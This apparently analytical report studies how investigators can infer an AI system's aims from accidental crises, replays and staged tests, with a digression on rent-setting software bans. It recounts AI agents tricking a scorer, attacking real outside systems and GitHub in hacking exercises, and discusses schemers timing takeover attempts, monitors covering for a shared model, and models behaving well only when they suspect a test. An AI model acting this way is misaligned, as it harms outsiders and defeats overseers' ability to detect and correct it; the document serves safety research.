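Agents with solvable tasks could have provided a good comparison, because they ran at the same time and on the same models as the agents with impossible tasks, and no agent chose its own task. If they had tried to deceive the scorer just as often, the impossible tasks would not explain the deception. If they had solved their tasks without trying to deceive the scorer, the case that impossible tasks triggered the deception would be much stronger.

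Wijk and colleagues do not break down their results by whether the agents' tasks were solvable, and their records would not have been enough to do so. OpenAI selected nearly all of the records by searching for agents that had been in contact with the message board. Suppose that 1,000 agents have solvable tasks and 1,000 have impossible ones. If 10 agents with solvable tasks and 100 with impossible tasks find the board, and 60% of each group then join an attack, records of only the agents on the board would show no difference between the groups, even though the rates among all agents are 0.6% for solvable tasks and 6% for impossible ones.

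In the board's early hours, most of the messages were about finding valid solutions, but by July 10 attempts to trick the scorer dominated. That order fits agents that preferred honest solutions, but it also fits agents that wanted a passing score and tried the most obvious route first. The agent that founded the board seems to have been looking for a way to cheat before it concluded that its task was impossible. If so, the impossibility of the task may have strengthened an existing tendency to cheat.

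The inquiry had other limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact what they published. It removed some context about how the main model, which was unreleased, was trained. That model accounted for about 95% of the agents, but the investigators could not run it to resample its decisions. They relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material, even though it accounted for the other 5% or so of the agents. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and could not rule out that it had misled them.

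Anthropic later tested its own models in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Researchers had also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage cheating on scores, and it attacked in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that learning to chase scores can lead to such attacks, but it is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's agents, which had different training.

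### What the accidents contributed and what the experiments added

Anthropic would probably not have run these experiments without the accidents. Before them, it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. The accidents also showed, as no simulation could, that its models would do real damage in those conditions.

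However, the incidents alone were misleading about the models' motives. In July, Anthropic concluded from the same records of the three incidents that the models had mostly made an honest mistake and that the internal model had behaved best. Closer reading of the records changed part of that view, for instance by showing that Mythos 5 had never tested whether the internet was real. Most of the change came from experiments: the reruns with edited evidence, the fresh copies that judged each output alone, and the questions put to a paused model.

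At OpenAI, by contrast, the accident itself provided more of the evidence. Because the tasks were impossible, they distinguished two objectives that would have looked the same in successful runs on solvable tasks, and the agents left tens of thousands of messages showing which one they pursued. But without reruns, nobody knows how often the same agents would have acted differently with a solvable task, a working way to give up, or accurate information about the scorer.

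Outsiders have not yet confirmed Anthropic's findings, which rest largely on automated graders that Anthropic designed. In September, the company signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and additional transcripts. No results appear to be public yet. A comparable study of OpenAI's main model would be harder to arrange, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack and has closed it to researchers.

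## Can new rules or new capabilities show whether an AI shares its users' aims?

The impossible tasks at OpenAI showed that many agents preferred a passing score to a genuine solution, but not why they wanted the score. An agent may value the score for its own sake, or it may want to stay in use, either for its own sake or to reach some later goal. These motives lead to the same behaviour as long as high scores serve them all. A new rule or capability might change which actions serve which motive.

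### Motives that look alike in training

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* sorts such motives using what it calls the behavioral selection model. Training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to rewarded actions, so a motive is more likely to survive if it makes the AI act in ways that get that motive selected. Three families of motives do this well:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward.
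- Schemers want something else, such as long-term power, and try to get selected because it will help them later.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives that together produce highly rewarded behaviour. One such motive might be to write the expected answer into a program whenever a test is faulty.

Fitness-seekers have different aims. A reward-seeker aims for a high score on its current task, whatever happens afterwards. An influence-seeker aims to be the one doing the work after deployment, and will give up reward to achieve this. An AI that shares its users' aims might do nearly as well in training as any of these.

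Redwood Research gives a reason to think fitness-seekers are more likely than schemers. A schemer has to keep checking whether getting selected still serves its later goal. In training it always does, so the check never changes what the AI does and might disappear. The argument is speculative, and Redwood Research expects real systems to have less clear-cut motives than either type.

### Where the motives come apart

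The table extends this analysis to three events that nobody planned as tests. It treats each motive as if it were the system's only one.

| What the system wants | Staff stop checking part of its work | The penalty for a known breach rises | A fault lets it set its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its users want | No change | No change, if it already avoided the breach | Leaves the score alone and reports the fault |
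| Reward on the current task | Neglects whatever no longer affects the score | Fewer breaches that would lower the score | Sets the score to the maximum |
| Influence in deployment | Neglects the work only if nobody is likely to find out later | Fewer breaches that might get it replaced | Leaves the score alone and may report the fault |
| Long-term power | Behaves well unless it has a good chance of lasting success | Fewer breaches that might get it replaced | Leaves the score alone unless the fault offers lasting control |
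| A mixture of narrow motives | Mostly carries on as before | Little change until someone retrains it | No clear prediction |

The scoring fault identifies the reward-seeker. Redwood Research describes a planned version, called an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its training process inside an isolated container. A pure reward-seeker should take the maximum reward even if it expects developers to remove it afterwards. But the AI may not believe the offer, and if developers train against the results, they may teach it to disbelieve the next one. An accidental fault doesn't require the AI to trust a promise, although the AI may still suspect a trap.

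But the fault doesn't distinguish an AI that shares its users' aims from an influence-seeker or a schemer, since all three may leave the score alone and report the problem. Telling them apart requires an event in which the AI can't both do what users want and stay in use.

Suppose a scheming AI gets nothing if it tries to seize control and fails. Let p be its chance of success if it tries now, and w its chance if it waits for a better moment. It tries now only if p > w. An outage might raise p from 0.1% to 1%, but if w is 5%, the AI will still wait and behave well. If the company then announces that it will delete the AI next month, w may drop almost to zero, making even a 1% chance worth taking. The announcement could therefore reveal more than the outage, even though it weakens no safeguard.

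The model leaves out quieter forms of subversion. Redwood Research points out that an AI with only a slight interest in long-term power might still undermine its developers when it is unlikely to be caught, because it would lose little reward by doing so.

### A new penalty

Return to the week in which the medicine allocator has 700 doses and four of its 10 clinics can't report. Suppose the health ministry begins to audit silent clinics. It visits each one with probability q, and any shortfall it finds goes into the report with its penalty multiplied by m. An allocator with objective S, which counts only reported shortfalls, now minimises

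6(100 − a)² + 4qm(100 − b)²

where a is the number of doses for each reporting clinic and b the number for each silent one. This is the formula for an allocator that pursues N but doubts whether silent clinics are open, with qm in place of its probability that they are. The best division is therefore

b = 100 − 300/(4 + 6qm)

Without audits, the silent clinics get 25 doses each if the allocator divides the leftovers equally. If audits visit half of these clinics and m = 1, they get 57 each. An allocator that has objective N and knows the clinics are open sends each of them 70 doses with or without audits, so an increase from 25 to 57 shows that the allocator responds to the penalty.

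If the ministry visits one clinic in ten but multiplies the penalty by ten, qm equals 1 and S also leads to 70 doses everywhere. Patients benefit, but the rule hides the difference between the two objectives. If the ministry then doubles the penalty, the difference reappears. Under S, silent clinics get about 81 doses, while reporting clinics get only 62.5.

Compliance before and after the rule is harder to interpret. An allocator that sends 70 doses both times doesn't have objective S, but it may have sent them because it aimed to stay in use and expected somebody to visit the silent clinics eventually. A schemer could reason the same way.

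An allocator that shares its users' aims might also respond to the penalty, because a new rule can give it information. It may have assumed that the silent clinics had stocks of their own. When the ministry decides to audit them, the allocator learns that shortages there are serious, and it sends more. A better test would change the chance of detection without changing the allocator's information about patients. For example, if the audit team's cars break down and the allocator receives that news, deliveries to silent clinics should fall under S but not under N.

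Withdrawing permission can also be informative. Some developers use inoculation prompting, which means training a model with prompts that contain instructions to exploit flaws in the scoring. A model that exploited them only out of obedience should stop when those instructions are removed. Redwood Research regards any exploiting that continues as evidence of misalignment. But that evidence wouldn't identify the motive, because a schemer might exploit the scoring to keep training from removing its scheming.

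A new scoring rule can expose finer differences between agents' aims. In basic reinforcement learning, training strengthens each action according to the rewards that follow it. If an agent gets one score at the end of a task, that score reinforces every action equally. An agent that chooses each action only for that action's own reward then behaves exactly like one that wants the best score for the whole task. Once operators start scoring steps separately, the first agent may improve a step's score in ways that harm the overall task. Redwood Research thinks the first agent might be the safer of the two, because taking over with a single action would be almost impossible.

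### Bans on rent-setting software

American cities and states have recently changed the rules for software landlords use to set rents. San Francisco's *Use and Sale of Algorithmic Devices Prohibited* bars landlords from using software that processes competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents or occupancy levels. If RealPage's rent-setting programs used such data to maximise landlords' joint profit, rents should fall and occupancy rise in buildings that lose access to the data.

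Doane, Froeb and two colleagues predict the opposite in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*. They argue that a landlord who can see rivals' empty apartments will cut rents to compete, so losing the data would weaken competition. Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. In principle, whether rents rise or fall after a ban could help decide between these accounts.

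There appears to be no careful before-and-after study of the bans yet. Two newspaper columns give raw figures. The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) reports that rents rose 16.9% in a year in San Francisco and 7.3% in New York City, both of which have bans. The Los Angeles Times' *Rent algorithms aren't the issue. California just needs more housing* (2026) also says that San Francisco's rents have risen since its ban, and attributes the rise to a housing shortage.

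These figures provide almost no evidence about the software. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that joint-profit pricing added roughly 1.4% to rents, so even if a ban removed all of that increase, a rise 12 times as large could easily hide the effect. Cities with the worst rents may also be the most likely to pass a ban, in which case the ban is partly a response to the rents it is supposed to change.

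The closest thing to a before-and-after study is the UC Berkeley School of Information's *Key Findings*, which considers RealPage's purchase of LRO. *Key Findings* reports that use of the software can predict higher rents, but that it is unclear whether coordination is the reason.

Bans that begin at different times would allow a better comparison. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists bans that took effect in Philadelphia in February 2025, Providence in May 2025 and Minneapolis in March 2026. Economists could compare similar buildings in cities with and without a ban in effect. They would first have to find out which buildings use the software, which landlords don't have to disclose, according to *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026). Rules also overlap, and GlobeSt's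 *Decoding San Diego's New Apartment Rent Algorithm Ordinance* (2025) reports that a state law was due to overtake San Diego's ordinance on January 1, 2026.

Because people can respond to a rule before it takes effect, it is hard even to choose a starting date. Rockville, Maryland, voted for its ban in July 2026, but the ban takes effect only on January 1, according to WTOP News' *Rockville becomes first city in Maryland to ban algorithmic pricing* (2026). Landlords have months to switch programs or sign leases before then. In Berkeley, RealPage sued in April 2025, before the ban's start date, and the city then paused the ban until March 2026, according to Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent Setting Software* (2025). An economist who used Berkeley's original date would be looking for a response to a rule that wasn't in force.

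A rent-setting program has no information about a vote on a new rule unless someone enters it, so any response before the rule takes effect comes from landlords or programmers. An AI agent that reads the news could respond on its own. Investigators would therefore need the agent's records from before the rule was announced, because records from just before the rule took effect may already include the agent's preparations.

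Legal settlements can also change the software itself. According to the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin (2025), RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department bars it from using competitors' sensitive nonpublic data either to recommend rents or to train its models. Doane and colleagues add that the data it does use must be at least 12 months old. If rents change afterwards, the cause may be a different program rather than the old program's response to a new rule.

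In November 2026 a federal court approved a separate settlement worth nearly $360 million to renters, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Companies pay that penalty, and it would not affect the software's choices unless somebody changed the program or its instructions.

### Three kinds of capability release

A company may release new capabilities by replacing one model with another. Researchers are then studying a different model, as they are when a backup model takes over during an outage. If the new model breaks rules that the old one followed, the old one may have had different aims, or it may have had the same aims but lacked the skill to pursue them.

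A new tool or role for the same model is more useful, because operators can keep the model unchanged. Suppose a coding agent's usual monitor fails, and the operator has another copy of the agent's model check the agent's work. Redwood Research argues that a reward-seeking monitor would probably report misbehaviour, because its reward doesn't depend on what happens to the agent. An influence-seeking monitor might stay silent if a report could lead the company to withdraw the model they share. If a monitor clearly recognised serious misbehaviour but didn't report it, that would therefore be evidence against both simple reward-seeking and a wish to serve users.

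The test doesn't work for attacks too subtle for developers to recognise. A reward-seeker may not report them because it doesn't expect a reward for doing so. A new tool or role also brings new instructions, which may change the persona, so investigators need to know what else the operator added to the prompt.

When a competitor releases a better model, an assistant's situation changes but the assistant itself does not. If users then ask whether they should switch, an assistant that shares their aims would recommend the new model to those it would serve better. An assistant that is trying to stay in use has a reason to hide the new model's advantages. If an assistant was candid about weaker competitors but misleads users about this one, that is some evidence that it is trying to keep its users.

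This works only if the assistant has accurate information about the competitor, and its training may have ended before the release. The company may also have told the assistant to promote company products. A reward-seeker could give either answer, depending on whether its training rewarded candour or loyalty.

### When a system gains influence over crises

New tools can also let a system affect events it previously could not influence. If the system had a hidden preference about such an event, that preference may then start to affect its behavior.

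Suppose the earlier allocator, which pursues N but also gets a reward of 1,000 for every week of low supply, begins to order the medicine itself. A week counts as low if supply is at least 50 doses short. If the allocator orders 950 doses, each clinic is 5 short and the total penalty is 250. The reward is larger than the penalty, so the allocator creates a shortage. If it pursued N alone, it would order 1,000 doses.

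If a week counted as low only when the supply was at least 200 doses short, the penalty would be 4,000. The allocator would then order 1,000 doses, and its preference would stay hidden even though the allocator could now act on it. The penalty equals the gain from acting on the preference at a shortage of 100 doses.

When the allocator's own order causes a shortage, the shortage is no longer exogenous, so the order becomes the evidence. It needs to be interpreted as carefully as any other choice, because an allocator with objective N might also order 950 doses if it wrongly believed that the clinics had 50 in stock.

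Regulators have considered a financial version of this problem. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that trading models might learn that market stress gives them more chances to profit, and might then act to make stress more likely. It added that collusion and other harmful behaviour could emerge without the human manager intending it or knowing about it.

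The warning applies even to a model that doesn't value crashes for their own sake. Suppose a model holds a position that will gain $5 million in a crash, and selling heavily to push prices down costs it $1 million. Selling pays if it raises the chance of a crash by more than 20 percentage points. A small trader will never have that much influence, so it has no reason to sell, whether it seeks profit at any cost or also avoids destabilising the market. The two objectives lead to different actions only when the trader is large enough to have that influence.

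That influence may grow gradually as clients add money, leaving investigators no clear date for a before-and-after comparison. They would do better to compare how the model behaved when it managed different amounts of money, and check whether it began selling into weak markets at about the amount where doing so became profitable.

The Bank of England presented the danger as a possibility, and said in the same report that autonomous AI trading models didn't yet appear to be in widespread production. In its 2026 *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank judged that risks from AI are likely to increase, potentially rapidly. It is now running simulations that will focus on herding, in which many traders sell together and make a fall in prices worse, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Models may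 herd because they are built alike, even if none of them would profit from a crash. A simulation would test the 2025 warning only if some of its models stood to profit from a crash and traded on a large enough scale to help cause one.

### What finite tests leave open

Simulations have a further weakness if the models in them can tell that they are being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this under three assumptions:

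1. The evaluator sees behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
2. The AI can act on signs that it is being tested.
3. Two hypotheses about its underlying aims predict the same behaviour in those situations and different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test limited to those situations can tell the two hypotheses apart. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability. It follows because the probability of any recorded exchange depends on the evaluator's inputs and the AI's responses to them. The probability of each response is the same under both hypotheses, so the probability of each possible record is also the same.

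The conclusion nearly restates the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a limit that applies only when the assumptions hold. The practical question is whether real models meet them. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation but behave differently when the same intention was only implicit. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how often it does so by accident.

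Another example in the paper shows why a change of behaviour outside the test is also hard to interpret. An agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One kind of agent relies on the rails to find its way and fails without them. Another aims to take as few steps as possible and treats the rails as a sign to follow the safe path. Both pass every test and enter the lava when the rails are missing, but only the second is pursuing a different aim. An investigator might tell them apart by checking whether the agent's dangerous routes are consistently shorter.

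Santos-Grueiro also limits how far behaviour in tests and in real use can differ. Let R be whether the AI is in a test or in real use, with equal probability, and let Z be everything it observes. The mutual information I(Z;R) measures how much Z reveals about R. If V is the largest difference in the probability of any action, then

V ≤ √(2 I(Z;R))

Suppose the only clue to the setting is a signal that is right 60% of the time. The mutual information is then about 0.020 (using natural logarithms), so no action can be more than about 20 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other. If the signal is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to about 86 points.

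The limit is useful for crises only if the test closely resembles the crisis. An ordinary test of the allocator differs from a real shortage in many obvious ways, and the allocator should act differently in a shortage whether or not it believes it is being watched.

### Whether a model takes a crisis for a test

A system that behaves well only when it suspects a test might reveal other aims in a real crisis. Because nobody designed the crisis, it lacks the regular features of a test, and it contains far more detail than an evaluator could invent.

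But the model may still believe that it is in a test, as Anthropic's models did when they mistook the real internet for a simulation. Emergencies may even make this mistake more likely, because real ones are rare and developers can simulate thousands. Suppose 1% of ordinary requests are tests, but 90% of emergencies are. A model that sees an emergency should then raise its estimate of the chance that it is in a test from 1% to 90%. Details that are nine times as likely in a real emergency as in a simulated one would lower that estimate only to 50%.

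A schemer that mistakes a real crisis for a test will probably behave well, and investigators may wrongly conclude that it shares its users' aims. An AI that does share those aims may be careless if it makes the same mistake and thinks nobody can get hurt.

Some reward-seekers may act as if they are in training no matter how strong the evidence that they aren't. Redwood Research suggests that training could favour this habit, because an AI that wrongly believes it is in real use may make less effort and lose reward. Even if a crisis convinced such an AI that nobody was testing it, that wouldn't change its behaviour. Other fitness-seekers give more weight to motives other than reward as they become surer that they are in real use. Their behaviour in a convincing crisis may reveal more about those motives, good or bad, than about the desire for reward that shaped their behaviour in training.

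Even a model that knows the crisis is real may behave well for strategic reasons. Under the earlier rule, a schemer waits whenever it would have a better chance of success later. An influence-seeker protects its reputation if people will read the logs afterwards, which is more likely after an emergency than after an ordinary day. Serious misconduct by a model that had accurate information and believed its actions were real would be much stronger evidence about its aims than good conduct in the same crisis.

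Investigators can check part of this afterwards. They can build a replica from the records of the crisis and ask frozen copies of the model to tell excerpts of the replica from excerpts of the crisis. If the copies are right at most 55% of the time, the rate of any given behaviour can differ by at most about 10 percentage points between the two. Investigators can also run the replica many times. But a copy may notice more than it admits, because an influence-seeker or a schemer has a reason to pretend that it can't tell the difference.

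## How much can one crisis teach, and how many are needed?

Investigators can run a replica of a crisis hundreds of times, but the crisis itself happened only once. To measure how much it can teach them, they can compare how probable the system's behaviour was under each rival objective. The likelihood ratio is one of these probabilities divided by the other, and Bayes' theorem shows how to use it:

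odds after the crisis = odds before the crisis × likelihood ratio

Suppose doses are short in a week when a network failure stops four of the medicine allocator's 10 clinics from reporting. Neglect here means ordering much less for the silent clinics than for the rest. Assume its probability is 0.8 under objective S, which counts only reported shortfalls, and 0.2 under objective N, which counts every shortfall. Neither probability is 0 or 1, because an allocator with objective S may not detect the network failure, and one with objective N may mistake the silent clinics for closed ones.

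If the allocator neglects the clinics, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so even odds become 4 to 1 in favour of S, a probability of 80%. If it treats all the clinics alike, even odds become 4 to 1 in favour of N.

If the allocator neglects the clinics again in a second, independent crisis of the same quality, the odds rise to 16 to 1. A third such crisis raises them to 64 to 1 and a fourth to 256 to 1, so reaching 99 to 1 takes four crises if the allocator neglects the clinics in all of them. An allocator with objective S would do that only about 41% of the time. Each time it treated the clinics alike, that result would cancel one of the neglects. Investigators therefore need neglects to outnumber results of equal treatment by four, which takes 6.7 crises on average.

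The starting odds matter too. If investigators had good reason to give S a 1 in 100 chance at first, four neglects in a row would raise the odds to only about 2.6 to 1 in favor of S.

### Models that don't last long enough

If such crises come every two years, four of them take eight years. Operators who replace the model every six months will go through 16 models in that time. If crises strike at random at this rate, a given model has about a 22% chance of facing at least one before it is replaced, and about a 1 in 7,500 chance of facing at least four.

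Six months may be an overestimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation that found Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

Evidence about an old model keeps some value if developers train each new model in much the same way. Suppose each replacement has its predecessor's objective with probability 0.7, and is otherwise equally likely to have N or S. After one crisis shows neglect, the probability of S is 80%. It falls to 71% for the first replacement and to 57% for the fourth, which faces the next crisis. Even if every crisis shows neglect, the odds of S never rise above about 5.6 to 1, because the four replacements between crises undo most of each increase.

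Models can behave very differently in the same situation. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub during a test at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later replayed one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. An investigator who assumed that those models would act as Mythos 5 had would usually have been wrong.

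### A thousand copies in one crisis

Many copies of one model may face the same crisis, which could make up for the shortage of crises if the copies were independent. Suppose a network failure hits 1,000 regions, each with its own copy of the allocator, and 800 copies neglect their silent clinics while the other 200 do not. With independent copies, these results would multiply the odds by 4⁶⁰⁰, a number with more than 360 digits.

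The copies aren't independent, because they share their training and instructions and may read the same news. If one copy with objective N takes silence to mean that a clinic has closed, the others probably do too. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 copies neglect the clinics or none do, and the probability that they all do is 0.8 under S and 0.2 under N. Seeing all 1,000 neglect the clinics then gives a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as seeing a single copy do so.

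Survey statisticians have a rough guide to the cases in between. If n observations have a correlation of ρ with one another, an average over them is about as precise as an average over

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 copies, this comes to about 10 if ρ is 0.1, two if ρ is 0.5 and 1.1 if ρ is 0.9. More copies can never raise it above 1/ρ. They do show how consistently the model behaves in that crisis, so investigators can rule out the possibility that one odd order was a fluke. They can't rule out an explanation that all the copies share.

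Economists run into the same difficulty when a policy changes in only a few places. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) simulated 100 places without a new policy and a few with it, and gave the policy no effect. A standard test should wrongly report an effect 5% of the time, but it did so 84% of the time with one place under the new policy, 35% with two and 15% with five.

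The test goes wrong when only one place has the policy, because a single place always matches its own average exactly. The usual formula therefore gives zero variation among places with the policy, and in the simulation it understated the true variance by a factor of about 99. Adding places without the policy doesn't help, because the test's reliability depends on how many places have the policy. Similarly, data from five hundred ordinary weeks before a crisis don't make up for having only one crisis to study.

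Conley and Taber, in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, show that groups without a policy change can't make the estimated effect more accurate, but can be used to estimate how far off it is likely to be. Investigators could likewise use ordinary weeks to see how much the allocator's orders fluctuate for no particular reason. They would have to assume that orders fluctuate no more in an emergency. Alvarez and colleagues identify that assumption as the weak point of such methods, and it seems doubtful for an allocator under strain.

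A single shock that reaches many places at once is misleading in a similar way. Moreno-Louzada, Figueira and Picchetti (2025), in *Microfoundations and the Causal Interpretation of Price-Exposure Designs*, a paper still in progress, examine studies of how one world price affects regions with different exposure to it. In their example, a rise in the price of gold affects the parts of the Brazilian Amazon that have gold to mine. Under the conventional calculation, mining had a statistically significant effect in increasing homicides. Their calculation makes the margin of error about twice as large, and the effect is no longer significant. Their method becomes reliable as the data cover more periods, with more movements in the price.

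In *Non-Random Exposure to Exogenous Shocks*, Borusyak and Hull (2020) propose listing the other shocks that could equally have happened. In China, new high-speed railways seemed to raise employment by giving regions better access to markets. Borusyak and Hull estimated how much access each region could expect to gain by swapping the lines China had built with similar ones it had planned but not built. When they adjusted for that expected gain, the apparent effect vanished, because employment had grown in the regions that stood to gain from railways whether or not the lines were built.

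There are 210 ways to choose four of the allocator's 10 clinics. If all 210 sets were equally likely to fall silent, and silence made no difference to the orders, the silent clinics would have only a 1 in 210 chance of being the four with the smallest orders. But if the network has three cables and exactly one was bound to fail, only three outcomes were possible. The corresponding chance then can't be lower than 1 in 3, however carefully investigators measure the orders.

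### Seven runs from one partner

Anthropic's accidents can count as seven observations, four or one, depending on the question. A Claude model broke into outsiders' systems in seven runs of Anthropic's hacking exercises. In four of those runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, and Anthropic describes these four as largely similar. They may also have influenced one another, because the model found user accounts in the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. Such traces give a model more reason to think that the company is part of the exercise.

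That leaves four incidents with four models. One partner built all the exercises, and every prompt wrongly described them as having no internet access and left out which systems were in scope. The incidents provide perhaps four observations of how Claude models behave in this partner's faulty exercises, but possibly only one of how they behave when something goes wrong in general. Even the four are hard to combine because Anthropic trained the models months apart and in different ways.

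Reruns don't change this count. Anthropic notes that drawing more answers from the same points in a record would add little precision, because those answers correlate highly. Wijk and colleagues describe how the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face accident read one another's messages, which made them even less independent than ordinary copies.

Accidents at other companies add some variety. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into a real website in a test by Irregular, a safety-testing firm. The site had the same name as the fictional target, as in the Opus 4.7 incident. Kumari adds that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered a real website's database after an outside tester's error gave it internet access. These models were trained differently, so the accidents are evidence that the problem isn't unique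 to Anthropic. They provide much less evidence about other kinds of emergency, because the testers made almost the same mistake each time.

The AISI incident adds more to the evidence on Mythos 5 because it came from a different tester. In Anthropic's reruns of the earlier incident, Mythos 5 gave up its original route once it read a plain statement that the system was real. According to Kumari, AISI found that the model kept attacking the GitHub project even after repeatedly receiving information that its target was a real person with no part in the test. An honest mistake about what was real is a poor explanation for that. Another hundred reruns of the earlier incident would probably not have revealed this behaviour.

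### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's searches give some idea of how rare such accidents are. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company began looking only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of runs, in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during a hacking exercise. It found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, because the search left out a set of runs in which models also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

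The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

That is one incident in about 120 million transcripts, but the figure doesn't show how a model behaves when it has the opportunity to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 usually acted harmfully in Anthropic's simulated exercises, which offered that opportunity every time. The incidents may have been rare mainly because the opportunity was rare.

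The second search also gives only modest reassurance that nothing else happened. A search that missed 30% of all incidents at random would still have found all four known ones about 24% of the time.

### Restraint that nobody reports

People are more likely to notice an attack or a clinic without medicine than a model that could have done harm and didn't. AISI learned of the GitHub incident because its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. A model that considered the same attack and decided against it would not have triggered that alert.

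Suppose 100 regions go through similar crises, each with its own allocator. Staff report 90% of the cases of neglect, but only 10% of the cases in which the allocator treats every clinic alike.

| | If all have objective N | If all have objective S |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of neglect | 20 | 80 |
| Cases of equal treatment | 80 | 20 |
| Reports of neglect | 18 | 72 |
| Reports of equal treatment | 8 | 2 |
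| Share of reports that describe neglect | 69% | 97% |

A report picked at random will probably describe neglect under either objective. The likelihood ratio for such a report is 97/69, or about 1.4, whereas direct observation of a crisis would have given 4. If nobody ever reported equal treatment, the ratio would be 1 and the report wouldn't help distinguish N from S. An investigator who also knows that the 72 reports of neglect came from 100 crises has much stronger evidence, because N predicts far fewer such reports.

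AISI counted 122 runs, including the 112 without unsanctioned actions. Accidents rarely come with such a total. The other 10 runs included 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by one model. Axios ties the 19 to a few connected behaviours, so they aren't 19 separate pieces of evidence.

Selection can also favour cases in which a model behaved relatively well. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged the incident involving the company's internal research model, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and mentioned it in its reasoning.

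### Preparing for the next crisis

Operators can't choose when the next crisis comes, but they can raise its likelihood ratio by keeping complete logs. Much of the 0.2 probability of neglect under N comes from allocators that wrongly believe the silent clinics have closed. If a complete log shows that the allocator knew they were open, that probability might fall to 0.02, giving neglect a likelihood ratio of 40. Two such crises would take even odds to 1,600 to 1, far more than four crises would without the log.

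Keeping frozen copies of models helps with turnover, because operators can question and rerun a model long after they have replaced it, as Anthropic did with its accidents. They can also run a 2026 model through the records of a 2028 crisis, so that evidence about the older model continues to grow. However, the older model may recognise the rerun as a simulation, or continue a plan that another model started and that it would never have started itself.

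Investigators should predict probabilities as well as directions before the crisis. If they could raise the probability of neglect under N to 0.6 afterward, the likelihood ratio would shrink from 4 to 1.3. To choose the numbers beforehand, they could build test allocators with known objectives, put them through simulated reporting failures and count how often each kind neglects the silent clinics. They would need many simulations, because if four of 20 allocators with objective N neglected those clinics, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, and the likelihood ratio from about 1.8 to 14. They also have to define neglect beforehand, for example as an average order of less than 45 doses for the silent clinics.

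A short list of rival objectives keeps this work manageable, since even five form 10 pairs. But the list should leave room for an objective that nobody has thought of. Suppose investigators start with 45% on N, 45% on S and 10% on "something else", and assume that "something else" would lead to neglect half the time. After four neglects in a row, the odds of S against N are still 256 to 1, but the probability of S is only about 96%, and most of the remaining 4% is on the unnamed objective.

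Outside bodies could collect the results. Kumari reports that around 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter in October 2026 whose requests included a registry of significant AI safety incidents. Such a registry would provide much better evidence about objectives if it also recorded how many systems went through similar conditions without doing harm.

### Waiting for crises or staging them

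Investigators can stage an emergency in a simulation, or replay a real one from its records, instead of waiting for a natural crisis.

| | Natural crisis | Staged experiment | Replay of a recorded crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low on the day, but logs and snapshots have to be ready for years | Moderate, since someone has to build each scenario | Low once the records exist |
| Realism | High, though the model may still take it for a test | Limited by what designers can imagine and imitate | High up to the point where the replay starts |
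| Repeatability | None | High, but runs of one scenario resemble one another | High, but always from the same crisis |
| Harm | Real people bear it | Little, if the isolation works | Little, if the isolation works |

The condition about isolation is serious, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's accidents began as staged experiments.

The number of staged tests needed to match the evidence from one natural crisis depends mainly on how often the system recognises the tests. Suppose an allocator with objective S recognises nine tests in ten, and in those nine behaves exactly as an allocator with objective N would. It neglects the silent clinics in 26% of tests, compared with 20% for an allocator with objective N. One natural crisis then provides as much evidence as about 80 tests, measured by the average change in the logarithm of the odds. Testing still has the advantage, because a team could run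 80 tests long before the next crisis, two years away. But if the allocator recognises every test, the team can't distinguish the two objectives by running more of them.

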